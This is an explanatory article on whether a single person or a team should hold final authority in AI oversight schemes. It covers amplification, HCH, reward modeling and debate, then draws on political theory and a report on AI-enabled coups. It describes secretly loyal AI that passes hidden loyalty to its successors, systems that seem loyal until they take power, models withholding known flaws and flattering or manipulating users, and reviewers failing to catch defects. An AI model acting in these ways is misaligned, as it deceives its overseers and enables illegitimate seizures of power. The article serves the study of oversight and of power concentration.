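# Whether one person or a team must sit at the top of an AI oversight scheme

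## How oversight schemes leave some decisions to people at the top

An oversight scheme for artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which people, usually with AI help, judge and correct the behavior of AI systems that they could not check unaided. Researchers have proposed several such schemes since 2018. In these schemes, AI systems do most of the checking, and a few judgments go to a top-level overseer, the person or group whose decision the scheme treats as final. The founding papers mostly describe this overseer as one human or one user. Whether one person can fill the role or a group is needed depends on which decisions reach the top and why.

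### Why people cannot simply check the work

Developers train an AI system with a signal that separates good performance from bad. The rules supply this signal in the board game Go, and a person supplies it in image labeling. For some tasks, neither can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave the security of a large computer network as an example. One person cannot do that job, or take in enough of what the system observes to judge its performance. Economic policy is another example, since its results would provide a signal only after years. Developers may be tempted to use a quicker measure such as user satisfaction, but a system that pursues satisfaction scores hard enough may learn to manipulate users.

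Lack of expertise is part of the trouble. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, listed machine code as too technical for most people to evaluate, a corporate network as too complex, and a new gene in an ecosystem as too slow to show its effects. Speed and number have since become at least as pressing. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that sheer volume threatens to swamp human oversight long before AI output goes beyond what experts can understand. The AI company Anthropic offers a case. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The company concedes that lines of code overstate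 the real gain.)

Much of this output comes from agents, AI systems that run code, send messages and hand tasks to other agents as well as answer questions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition of such a system that human oversight happens much less often than the system's actions.

Requiring a person to approve every action does not close the gap. People who must approve one request after another stop reading them closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both treat this approval fatigue as a main reason why human review fails. Diligent reviewers also miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agents' work, but when they missed a silent defect, they had not produced the evidence that would have exposed it. Their confidence stayed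 about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied considerably.

A common taxonomy, used in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), places a human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). A growing number of decisions pushes people from the first role toward the third. The schemes below are meant to let someone far from the details still judge them.

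### Amplification and its limit, HCH

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed building the missing training signal from smaller judgments that a person can make. Their method, amplification, starts with a human expert, H, and an AI system, X, that at first answers at random. To answer a hard question, H gives a subquestion to a copy of X, reads the reply, chooses another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer from the replies. The engineers then train X to produce that final answer directly, without the subquestions. H can then answer slightly harder questions with several copies of the improved X, and their joint answers become the next training target. The paper uses Amplifyᴴ(X) to mean H and the copies working together. Amplifyᴴ(X) improves whenever X does, which gives X a better target to train on.

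Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of an AI system, X, estimate construction costs, forecast ridership and look for groups of passengers whom a design would serve badly, splitting each of these questions into smaller ones. Someone must then combine the findings and decide how to weigh shorter commutes for many passengers against lost connections for a few. They argue that a human must take part because the standard for a good answer is defined only by how the human, H, combines the findings.

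H does not have to split every question, because a second model learns to imitate H's moves and generates most of the training data. The experiments used no human. Instead, a hand-written program did the splitting on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The method worked with tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable, but, as the paper notes, it is not evidence that people can split real questions well.

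If amplification ran forever, it would reach the limit Paul Christiano calls HCH, "humans consulting HCH", in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, without end. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as a massive tree of humans, which training could reach only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. HCH is still useful because it bounds what amplification could achieve. If trees of people cannot reproduce a flash of insight, a system that imitates such a tree will probably lack it too. Hubinger adds that the tree's safety depends heavily on which humans are in it and what policy they follow. If the copies are all of one person, the tree has unlimited working time, but every judgment in it is that person's.

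*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes two versions of the scheme, which differ in how much the human does at each point in the tree. In one, the overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day and may read whatever fits in that time. In the other, the overseer sees only tiny inputs, about ten words of English at the safer end, because a longer one might contain a misleading argument or a threat that corrupts the overseer and then spreads through the copies. With inputs that small, engineers could record the human's response to every possible input in advance and use that table in place of the human. Human judgment would then lie in the rules for splitting questions, which somebody has to settle before training starts.

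### Recursive reward modeling

Leike and colleagues begin with a reward model, a system that learns from a user's feedback to score behavior as the user would. Engineers then train an agent to earn high scores. This works as long as the user can tell good outcomes from bad. For harder tasks, the user first trains an agent, A₁, on something easy to evaluate. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent, A₂, which helps evaluate A₃, and so on.

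For example, an agent proposes a plan to move a clinic's patient records to a new server over a weekend, and the clinic's manager sees nothing wrong with it. An assistant trained to find the most serious weakness in such plans points out that the old server will shut down on Saturday and the first backup will run on Sunday. The manager could not have found this flaw but can understand it, and judges whether it is real and how much it matters. That verdict is used to train the assistant on whether it found a true weakness and the planner on whether its plan stood up to the objection. A plan x is good if it stands up to every objection y. The formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) states that such a plan exists, where φ(x, y) means the manager judges that x stands up to y.

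Leike and colleagues compare their scheme to a company in which every manager evaluates only their own reports, up to a chief executive who receives instructions from the user. The user also teaches the agents at every lower level, but with each step up does a smaller share of the evaluation and works more abstractly, leaving details to systems that have earned trust. The paper leaves two problems open. If the user forgets to evaluate some aspect of the task, the next agent may push that aspect in any direction. Small errors in one agent's help may also grow into larger ones in the next, though the designers hope training can reduce them.

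### Debate and AI-assisted evaluation

In debate, two AI systems argue for their answers to a question before a human judge, who picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska, the other Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali. The Alaska system replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the Bali system answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not every argument about every destination.

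The hope rests on the claim, which Irving and colleagues call empirical, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In some formal settings this clearly holds. Suppose one debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when the true count is 78,498. Her opponent makes her say how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false, and he points to it. After about twenty halvings they disagree about only one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In complexity theory, a judge who can do only quick checks could verify a single submitted answer for problems in the class NP, but perfectly played debate would let the same judge decide problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy. Human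 judges are not algorithms, and many disputes cannot be reduced to a fact that anyone can look up.

Since human time is expensive, the same authors proposed letting a model decide most debates after training it to predict the human judge's verdicts, which remain the standard. Experimenters still use the basic form of debate. In the single-judge version of the experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters argue for three rounds and then the judge decides.

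AI-assisted evaluation is the simplest of these methods. A person judges AI output with the help of critiques, summaries or checks from other AI systems, without recursion. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to critique text summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The researchers also found that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, so an evaluator cannot assume that a model knows of no flaws because it raises no objection.

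This last method is the one in ordinary use in 2026. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using the more elaborate protocols in production. Anthropic, by contrast, has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change to its code before it merges. It estimates from a retrospective test that such review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that as developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself. Final human approval may also involve little scrutiny. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, a category in which a human supervises, corrects course and approves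 outputs. Bodkin and colleagues object that this definition doesn't require the human to understand what they approve.

### The judgments that reach the top

Escalation means passing a question up because the lower levels cannot settle it or are not allowed to. Designers can decide in advance when this happens, or a coordinating program can request review when it detects unusual behavior or rising costs. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) provides for both. Claims about which questions must go to the top tend to rest on three judgments, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a city has AI systems run its buses day to day, under a few pages of instructions and a file of earlier rulings.

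Suppose a river floods at night, and the fastest way to evacuate a district is to take every bus off the line that carries the hospital's night staff. Neither the instructions nor any earlier ruling covers whether that is acceptable, so this is a novel case. Syed and colleagues count meeting circumstances that designers did not anticipate among the basic features of agents. A ruling on this flood may also settle the next one, so how often novel cases reach the top depends on how many later cases each ruling covers.

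Two AI systems might disagree about a new transit timetable. One recommends it because the average journey becomes shorter, and the other opposes it because cleaners on the early shift lose their connection. More data might settle a disagreement about the forecast, but if the systems agree about every fact and weigh the passengers' interests differently, somebody has to choose, as in the transit example that Christiano and colleagues used.

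After a year, the city finds that the systems have cut average travel time, as it asked, by concentrating service in the center, which has left two outlying districts with almost no buses. Requiring hourly service in every district, even if average travel time rises, would revise the systems' goal, while ordering one more route would change only how they pursue it. Leike and colleagues make the same distinction between learning what to achieve, which comes from the user, and learning how to achieve it, which they leave to the agent.

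It is far from certain that people will keep all three. Christiano and colleagues expected X to learn value judgments along the way and eventually to help combine the considerations. Anthropic still counts choosing problems and deciding which results to trust as human strengths "for now". The company also tested its models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's next step to the human's in 64% of them, up from 51% five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had done badly, the figure is not evidence that the model has better judgment overall, but the increase suggests that the share of decisions left to people could shrink.

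### One person, an advised person or a team

The top-level role can take several forms. A single principal holds it alone, such as a mayor in the bus example who rules on the flood, the timetable and the goal with help only from AI systems. An advised principal also decides alone but relies on human advisers or technical staff, such as engineers who read the logs and tell the mayor which warnings to take seriously. A team at the top is two or more people who make final decisions by agreement or vote, such as a board of five that needs a majority of three.

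It is easy to miscount the people in charge when a principal relies on advisers. A mayor may be the only person who can approve decisions, but if the engineers who advise her resign or mislead her, she may be unable to run the scheme. A board can seem to have several principals, but if its members always vote with the chair, it has only one in practice.

The claim that a team must sit at the top can mean three things. It may mean that one person could not make the scheme work, for instance because more novel cases arrive in a day than anyone could rule on. Counts of cases and hours would be evidence for this. It may mean that one person would make the scheme work worse. For example, the mayor gets through her cases but misjudges how much a missed connection matters to passengers, because she has never taken an early bus. Comparing the decisions of individuals with those of groups would test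 this. Or it may mean that one person ought not to be allowed the role, however well they would fill it, because the passengers never agreed to be ruled by the mayor alone. Counts of hours are not evidence for or against this moral claim. Any of the three claims can be false while another is true. For example, a capable individual may be able to run the scheme alone even if there is a convincing moral case for a team.

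The number of people at the top matters politically because rulers have so far depended on trusted lieutenants, such as generals, police chiefs and heads of tax offices, to carry out or supervise what they cannot do alone. Lieutenants can refuse, stall or change sides. Anthropic describes a future in which organizations of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and names authoritarian surveillance of whole populations among the possible uses. If one person can oversee the AI systems that do such work, a ruler could do without many of the lieutenants who now supervise it. If the scheme needs a team, or engineers whom the ruler cannot replace, those people keep some power to refuse.

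## The case that one person is enough

People who think a single principal could run an oversight scheme argue that AI systems can do whatever a second or third person at the top would have done. They do not claim that one person can check everything. Their case rests partly on how researchers designed the schemes and partly on forecasts of what AI advisers and AI workers will be able to do.

### Schemes designed for one user

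Leike and colleagues limited their work on reward modeling to aligning one agent with one user. They set aside whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences against each other, and when an agent should disobey. They believe the method suits any ethical outlook and any legal or social framework, if people can supply enough feedback.

The design also keeps the user's workload down because the reward model does most of the scoring. An agent may need weeks of play to learn a single Atari game, and nobody could rate every move. The user judges only outcomes, and so does not need to know how to do the task or which early move led to a good result. A mayor, for example, can see that a bus timetable leaves passengers stranded without being able to draw up a better one. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing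 it. They concede that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may be as hard as working it out, although asking for an explanation usually makes checking the easier task again.

The choice of a single user shows that the training method doesn't require a second person, because one person can give the feedback the reward model learns from. But Leike and colleagues say the method depends on having enough feedback, and they don't show that one person could provide enough for a government or a large company. They chose a single user to simplify a technical problem, not to argue for leaving one person in charge, and a board that gave joint verdicts could fill the user's place just as well.

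HCH depends more completely on the judgment of one person, called Hugh. His copies can pass notes to one another, so the tree can do the work of a team of Hughs, or of many teams. Defenders conclude that HCH could match the mental labor of an economy the size of the United States. If they are right, the many workers a large organization needs could all be copies of one person.

In real training, however, each point in the tree would be an AI assistant that had learned to act in ways Hugh approves of, not a copy of Hugh. The argument therefore also depends on those assistants keeping to his standards on questions he never sees.

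### Whether more people add anything but speed

The tree would still be useless if Hugh were not clever enough for the problem. Christiano's answer is universality, the idea that a reasoner above some threshold of ability can work out anything that any other reasoner could, given enough time. He thinks chimpanzees fall short of the threshold, while most people above some level of intelligence pass it.

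The argument starts from the claim that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. A person with a pencil, plenty of paper and a list of instructions can also carry out any calculation that a computer can, one small step at a time. If both points hold, one patient person could eventually reach any conclusion that a group of experts could. Colleagues would speed up the work but would not add to the conclusions the person could reach. Since amplification supplies the equivalent of enormous amounts of time, the person at the top would not need colleagues.

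Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years, in 2,000 years of work. Suppose also that each drop of 20 IQ points makes a person 100 times slower. Someone with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. These figures are guesses and their exact size matters little, but the argument assumes that the slower person keeps making progress. If some people would stay stuck on the problem forever, extra time would not help them, and a more able colleague would add something that the tree could not.

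Some tasks are also hard to split into steps. A tree of people could play Go by searching through possible moves, but translation is harder to divide because a translator often cannot explain why one phrase sounds right. Christiano has accepted that such work may have to rely on statistical patterns that nobody can break down further. Other tasks depend on accumulated knowledge. If Hugh had never learned calculus, his copies could design a rocket only by building up a shared store of notes, with each copy handling a fragment. Even if the rocket flew, Hugh would not understand why, which is a problem for oversight because the person at the top is supposed to judge the result.

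Universality also concerns which conclusions a person could reach, so it does not settle which ones they will. Christiano expects an amplified assistant to reason in ways its overseer approves of, but not to arrive at the overseer's own conclusions. If the mayor never thinks to ask how early-shift cleaners get to work, copies of the mayor with more time to think may forecast travel very accurately and still not ask. A defender can reply that an AI adviser could raise the question, so the mayor doesn't need a human colleague to do it.

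### AI advisers in place of human ones

Rulers and executives rely on advisers for knowledge they lack. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy institute Forethought on how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could replace those advisers. They consider future AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, public administration and cyberattacks. One such system could do a month's thinking, perhaps a year's, in a day, and would know more than a person could learn in many lifetimes. A head of state could ask it for political advice, or ask whether the army's AI systems were loyal enough to support a coup. In the bus example, the mayor would no longer need engineers to explain which warnings in the logs were serious.

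AI advisers might also be more honest than human ones. Seth Herd's essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) discusses who should control artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Herd argues that much of the suffering under dictators came from bad information, because advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. One of his examples is a Soviet regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. Herd thinks a loyal superintelligence would almost eliminate such mistakes.

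Herd admits that current AI systems flatter their users heavily. He expects the problem to shrink, since a system that could not tell truth from wishful thinking would be bad at strategy and invention. But a system might still flatter a user who wanted it to, and Herd concedes that leaders collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions, and may order an AI to be gentle with them. The writer cousin_it, who exchanged drafts with Herd for about a month before both published, thinks rulers would do this because they want advisers who agree with them and would reject an AI that questioned their decisions. An honest adviser, whether human or AI, helps only a principal who wants honesty.

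AI may also become competent at some tasks before others. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview about the Forethought report, Davidson expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics. A computer can check a program or a proof at once, while a political strategy takes a long time to play out in a complicated society. A principal without human advisers would therefore depend on AI most for the kind of advice that is hardest to train AI to give.

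### Instructions from one source

A board has to agree on an instruction before an AI system can act on it. Its members may settle on vague wording that each of them reads differently, and majority votes among three or more options can cycle, with each option losing to another. A single principal avoids these problems. If the mayor's order to "protect essential journeys" is unclear, the system can ask the mayor what it means and get one answer. With one user, the problem of combining preferences, which Leike and colleagues set aside, does not arise.

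On AXRP, Davidson describes a political counterpart. A head of state who wants to remove checks on their power needs many people's help, so they have to offer justifications that supporters can rally behind. This limits how openly they can grab power. A leader whose policies AI systems carry out would have fewer people to persuade.

Having one principal does not remove every conflict between instructions. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. Only one person gives the orders, but the robots still face a conflict whenever an order is illegal. Designers could remove the conflict by telling the robots to ignore the law, but this would also remove a safeguard. A single principal can also contradict an earlier order, so even one person needs some discipline to give consistent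 instructions.

Bargaining has drawbacks, but it also gives people who must agree to an order a chance to object to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. One principal can direct AI systems with less friction, which is a fair argument that the scheme would be easier to run, but a much weaker argument that it would be run well.

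### How AI could replace a ruler's closest allies

The Forethought report extends this reasoning from a single scheme to a whole state. It describes how a leader could stop depending on soldiers, civil servants and other workers:

1. An army or government automates its work, perhaps to keep up with a rival country or to save money.
2. The leader insists that the new systems put the leader's orders first. In one scenario, a popular president demands this across the executive branch, officials resign in protest, and AI systems take their jobs.
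3. The systems carry out orders that people would have refused, and the leader uses them to take full control.
4. The leader replaces the remaining human supporters, including the closest allies, who had been needed only until the AI systems could do their work.

After replacing employees with obedient AI systems, the head of an AI company could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive alone. Each generation could then build the same loyalty into its successor, until an army buys weapons that secretly loyal systems designed.

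Forethought's argument requires AI that surpasses the top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power and can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. The three researchers estimate that if such systems needed about as much computing power as a human brain, AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock by 2030. They wrote in April 2025 that such abilities were far beyond any existing system, though many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five to ten years. The systems' loyalty, whether open or secret, would matter only if armies and governments used them. The argument does not require a single dominant AI company, and it applies to democracies as well as dictatorships.

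A leader would not need to control the whole army either. On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting each other, so a coup succeeds once they all believe that everyone else has accepted it. Davidson suggests that one person could seize power with the secret loyalty of 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a crisis.

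He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He also points out a serious technical obstacle for a company that wanted secret control of an automated army. The army would probably run hundreds of different AI systems on different kinds of equipment, and the company would have to get its work on all of them past military reviewers. A head of state could avoid much of this difficulty by openly demanding obedience as commander-in-chief.

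Even if every step worked and one person took over a country, that person might not be able to oversee the AI that made it possible. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say their argument holds even if nobody learns to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them. A ruler could seize power with systems that only seemed loyal, and keep it until those systems took it for themselves.

The report proposes a rule that no individual should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and it suggests two ways to arrange this. In the first, officers at lower levels would each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general could move a large force only through human subordinates. In the second, a large force could act together, but several people would have to approve its orders. Major changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

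The first arrangement brings back the trusted lieutenants whom AI had made unnecessary, and the second creates a team at the top. Neither would be needed if the technology required several people to run it. Forethought also warns that putting a group in charge is not sufficient protection, because a committee that interpreted the AI systems' rules could stage its own coup if the systems deferred to it completely.

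### Whether one controller would be safer than many

Most people who argue that one person could direct powerful AI see this as a danger, but Herd argues that it may be the least bad option. Herd assumes that one person could direct an obedient superintelligence, and asks whether this would be better than spreading powerful AI among many people who might use it against each other.

He argues against spreading such AI because it could invent new weapons and build still better AI. If many people had it, someone vicious enough to strike first might win. Unless defenders had an answer to every new kind of weapon, somebody would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop the weapons from being built. Whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to prevent.

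Herd's case for one controller rests on psychology. Past rulers lived in fear of rivals, and many faced death or torture if they lost power. Herd thinks that competition for power makes people worse, but that "secure power probably purifies". He argues that a ruler with no rivals, an honest AI adviser and unlimited wealth would give up almost nothing by being generous, and that most people care at least a little about others. He gives a 90–99% chance that the long-run outcome would be good or very good, and a 1–10% chance that a truly horrible person would gain control, with horrible results.

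In reply, cousin_it argues that how rulers treat their subjects depends mostly on how much more power the rulers have. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians while he was horrible to the people of the Congo. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler served by superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone. But a ruler who doesn't need people has less reason to keep them alive and well. cousin_it notes that the early United States did not need the labor of Native Americans, and this did not protect them. Herd himself accepts that rulers have historically treated their subjects according to how much they needed their loyalty, a need that AI would remove.

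The two also disagree about weapons. According to cousin_it, defenses improve along with attacks, so one person's AI could cure a virus that another person's AI had designed. Herd doubts this would hold for every weapon, and neither has evidence that could settle it.

A commenter summed up Herd's essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The commenter argued that people who hurt others for a small profit are bad, even if they take no pleasure in it. Herd replied that the powerful usually have more empathy than sadism, and that this would be enough once profit no longer mattered.

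The evidence for Herd's odds is thin. No ruler has ever held the kind of secure power he describes, so he treats history as only loosely relevant, and he calls the support from psychology indirect. One of his main historical examples is Russian serfdom, where he argues that nobles were usually selfish rather than cruel, but he says everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models. By his own figures, the chance of a horrible outcome could be as high as one in ten, and that outcome might be irreversible.

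Herd favors a small team over one person. He thinks a few cooperative people in control of one superintelligence would probably be safer, because averaging their wishes would remove most of the risk that one terrible person decides everything. This depends on the AI giving no member a way to gain by struggling against the others. He thinks it would be much better still if the group took its direction from a democratic process.

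## The case that a group of trusted people is still needed

The argument for keeping several people at the top is much older than AI. Political writers since ancient Greece have tried to explain why no ruler has yet governed a state alone. Some who apply their arguments to AI oversight want the person in charge to have capable human staff, while others want there to be people who can stop that person.

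### Why one ruler appoints others

Aristotle, in *Politics*, asks whether one man should have supreme power over everything in a state. He sets out the case that opponents of absolute monarchy made, part of which concerns the workload:

1. A state has more business than one man can easily supervise.
2. Only other people can supply the missing supervision, so a king appoints subordinates and uses their eyes, ears and hands as his own. (AI would have to falsify this premise.)
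3. Subordinates do what the king wants only if they are friends to him and his government, and a friend is an equal.
4. So a king already governs with people he treats as equals, and cannot consistently claim that he alone is fit to rule.

Nobody disputes that the work is too much for one person, but amplification would provide the extra help without involving other people. The argument about friendship would also fail, because an AI system could carry out a king's orders without being his friend or his equal.

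Aristotle also reports arguments about judgment. A crowd can judge many things better than any one person, just as a feast to which many guests contribute is better than one that a single host provides. Many people are also harder to corrupt, as a large body of water is harder to foul than a small one. One man may give his verdict in a rage, but a whole assembly is unlikely to lose its temper at once. Aristotle requires that the members keep to the law and that most of them be good citizens. Some object that a group can split into parties while one man cannot, and he answers only that the members are as good as the one man.

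He allows one exception, for a person or family whose virtue exceeds everyone else's combined. He thinks such a person should rule permanently. AI assistance would not qualify a ruler for this exception, because it increases the ruler's abilities without changing their character.

### Why rulers need willing supporters

In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, asked how a few people manage to govern so many. His answer starts from force:

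1. The governed always have more force than those who govern them.
2. A ruler's own bodily strength reaches only a little way.
3. Any further power comes from the opinion of people who think the ruler useful or entitled to rule, or who expect others to obey. (AI would have to falsify this premise.)
4. So even a despot has to win some people over.

The trusted group may be small. In Hume's example, the sultan of Egypt could drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he had to lead the mamluks, his soldiers, through their opinions. A ruler cannot rely on money and fear alone, because some people must already obey him well enough to hand out the pay or the punishment. Armed machines that obeyed regardless of anyone's opinion would remove the need for this group, and a despot would need only enough of them to replace the soldiers.

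Aristotle thought a lawful king should have guards strong enough to overpower a few individuals but weaker than the people as a whole. Citizens could check that limit by counting guards, but counting soldiers would give them little idea of an automated army's strength.

Political scientists have since turned the ruler's dependence on supporters into a formal account called selectorate theory. In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) argue that leaders do whatever keeps them in power, so how they act depends on how many people they have to keep happy, a group the theory calls the winning coalition. An American president needed about 35 million voters, while Kim Jong-il of North Korea needed seven or eight people. The head of a large bank depends on the senior managers and directors who could remove him. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think this dependence explains why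 banks kept paying bonuses after taxpayers rescued them.

Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, restates the model behind the theory. It has four groups, with N ≥ S ≥ W ≥ L: all residents (N), those with some possible influence on who leads (S), the winning coalition (W) and the leader (L). The leader spends money on public goods, which everyone enjoys, and on private rewards, which go only to the coalition. A rival makes a competing offer, and if any member of the coalition prefers it, the leader falls. But nobody knows whom the rival would keep once in office, so a defector has only a W/S chance of private rewards later. If the coalition has 300 members and the pool has 10,000, that chance is 3%. A supporter therefore stays as long as

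v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ).

Here v(g) is what the leader's public goods are worth to the supporter, u(z) is what the private rewards are worth, and δ measures how much the supporter cares about the future. The right-hand side is the rival's best opening offer. The long expression on the left is the future rewards that a defector would probably lose. Because of these rewards, the leader can keep supporters for less than the rival offers.

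The theory assumes that the winning coalition includes people besides the leader, and AI would have to make that false. If nobody else is essential, nobody can bring the leader down by backing a rival. The theory also predicts that leaders would want this, since the first of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's five rules for staying in power is to rely on as few people as possible.

Replacing supporters with AI could be dangerous for the leader during the transition. The original model assumes that supporters are sure of their places, which Zeilberger finds unrealistic given the purges of Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein. If supporters are as unsure of keeping their places under the leader as under the rival, the leader loses any long-term advantage and has to match the rival's best offer. A ruler who is visibly training AI to do the generals' work gives them reason to doubt their places. By this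 logic, the ruler would have to offer them the most just before AI could replace them.

### Arguments made for AI oversight

In the bus example, a ruling on the flood touches hospital staffing, drainage, drivers' hours and emergency law. No mayor knows all these fields. AI advisers can explain them, but their explanations help only someone who can tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one. A city can also lose this ability over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that governments that automate administrative work may lose their own experts, until they can no longer guide the systems or reverse their decisions, even when performance falls or the public's values change. This claim is theoretical and draws on work about how people lose control of agents who know much more than they do.

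People also have trouble finding their own mistakes. Aristotle notes that physicians who fall ill call in other physicians because their feelings may distort their judgment of their own case. Copies of the mayor in an amplification tree would not help her find her mistakes, since they would share whatever caused them. AI advisers might do better, but if they learned from her approval, they may have learned to overlook the same things she does.

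Another argument is that replacing people with AI could leave fewer people in a position to object. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, said in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many people willing to cooperate, which limits how extreme the project can be. She expects AI to remove this limit, and worries that AI systems that replace officials might have no good way to report wrongdoing.

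Employees can act as a check without any formal authority. A clerk who sees an illegal order can refuse it, leak it or later testify about it, and a conspirator has to worry that any clerk might do so. When fewer people are involved, a secret is easier to keep, and those who remain are easier to threaten or deceive.

An organization also constrains the person who nominally leads it. A chief executive inherits budgets, contracts and procedures, answers to a board that can dismiss them, and signs many decisions that began as someone else's proposal. Some people therefore doubt that any large organization really has one person in charge, and AI staff may not change that. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect that politicians in an automated state might formally make the decisions while relying on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and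 what the existing law is. The leader would then still be constrained, even without human staff.

### Staff or a veto

These arguments do not all lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the mayor orders every bus off the hospital line during the flood, and goes ahead even after her engineers warn her that this will leave a ward without nurses. If the scheme needs the engineers only for their knowledge, a single principal with advisers is enough. If it needs somebody who can stop her, it needs a team at the top, or at least people whose cooperation she cannot replace.

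The workload argument shows only that the person in charge needs staff. Aristotle asks what difference it makes whether a king's subordinates were always there or he appointed them himself. The difference is that he can dismiss the ones he appointed. The same passage quotes Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Homer, wishing for ten good councillors, but he would still have commanded alone if he had got them. The argument from specialist knowledge also supports only staff, since an expert can inform a ruling without having a vote on it. The danger that governments will lose their experts is a reason for the city to keep engineers on its payroll, but not a reason to give them seats on a board.

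The argument about finding one's own mistakes supports something between sole and shared control. A sick physician can ignore a second opinion but has every reason to want an accurate one, whereas a mayor whose own order stranded patients may prefer not to know. The city then needs an auditor she cannot dismiss, such as one the council appoints, but the auditor needs no vote on bus routes. Similarly, employees who might report wrongdoing need protection from dismissal and somebody outside to tell, such as a court or a newspaper, but not a share in final decisions.

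Aristotle's argument about anger supports giving colleagues a vote. A furious ruler can send advisers out of the room, so a calmer colleague helps only if that colleague can hold up the decision. The feast argument supports a vote less firmly, because a ruler could collect many opinions and then decide alone.

Hume's soldiers and the members of a winning coalition have a veto in practice, even if no law grants them one, because the ruler falls without them. But they can use it to serve their own interests. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, Julius Caesar tried to lighten the people's debts, and the friends who held those debts killed him. Robert Mugabe ruined Zimbabwe's economy, but he always paid his senior officers, even during famine and cholera.

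Formal votes have the same weakness when only a few people hold them. Twelve votes were enough to decide where FIFA, world soccer's governing body, would hold its World Cup, a tournament with a budget of about $4 billion. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith repeat a BBC program's allegation that the going bribe for one vote was about $800,000. In their theory, a leader who depends on millions of people cannot afford to bribe them all and has to offer public goods instead. A board of five might therefore be large enough to stop an angry mayor but far too small to make her serve the passengers. The theory supports having a large electorate behind the board much more strongly than it supports the idea that a few trusted people would govern well.

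### If rulers stop needing human labor

People who think lieutenants are replaceable accept most of this history, but reply that it describes what rulers needed when people did the work. Kulveit and colleagues develop this reply in their account of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI takes over more work, without any sudden seizure of power.

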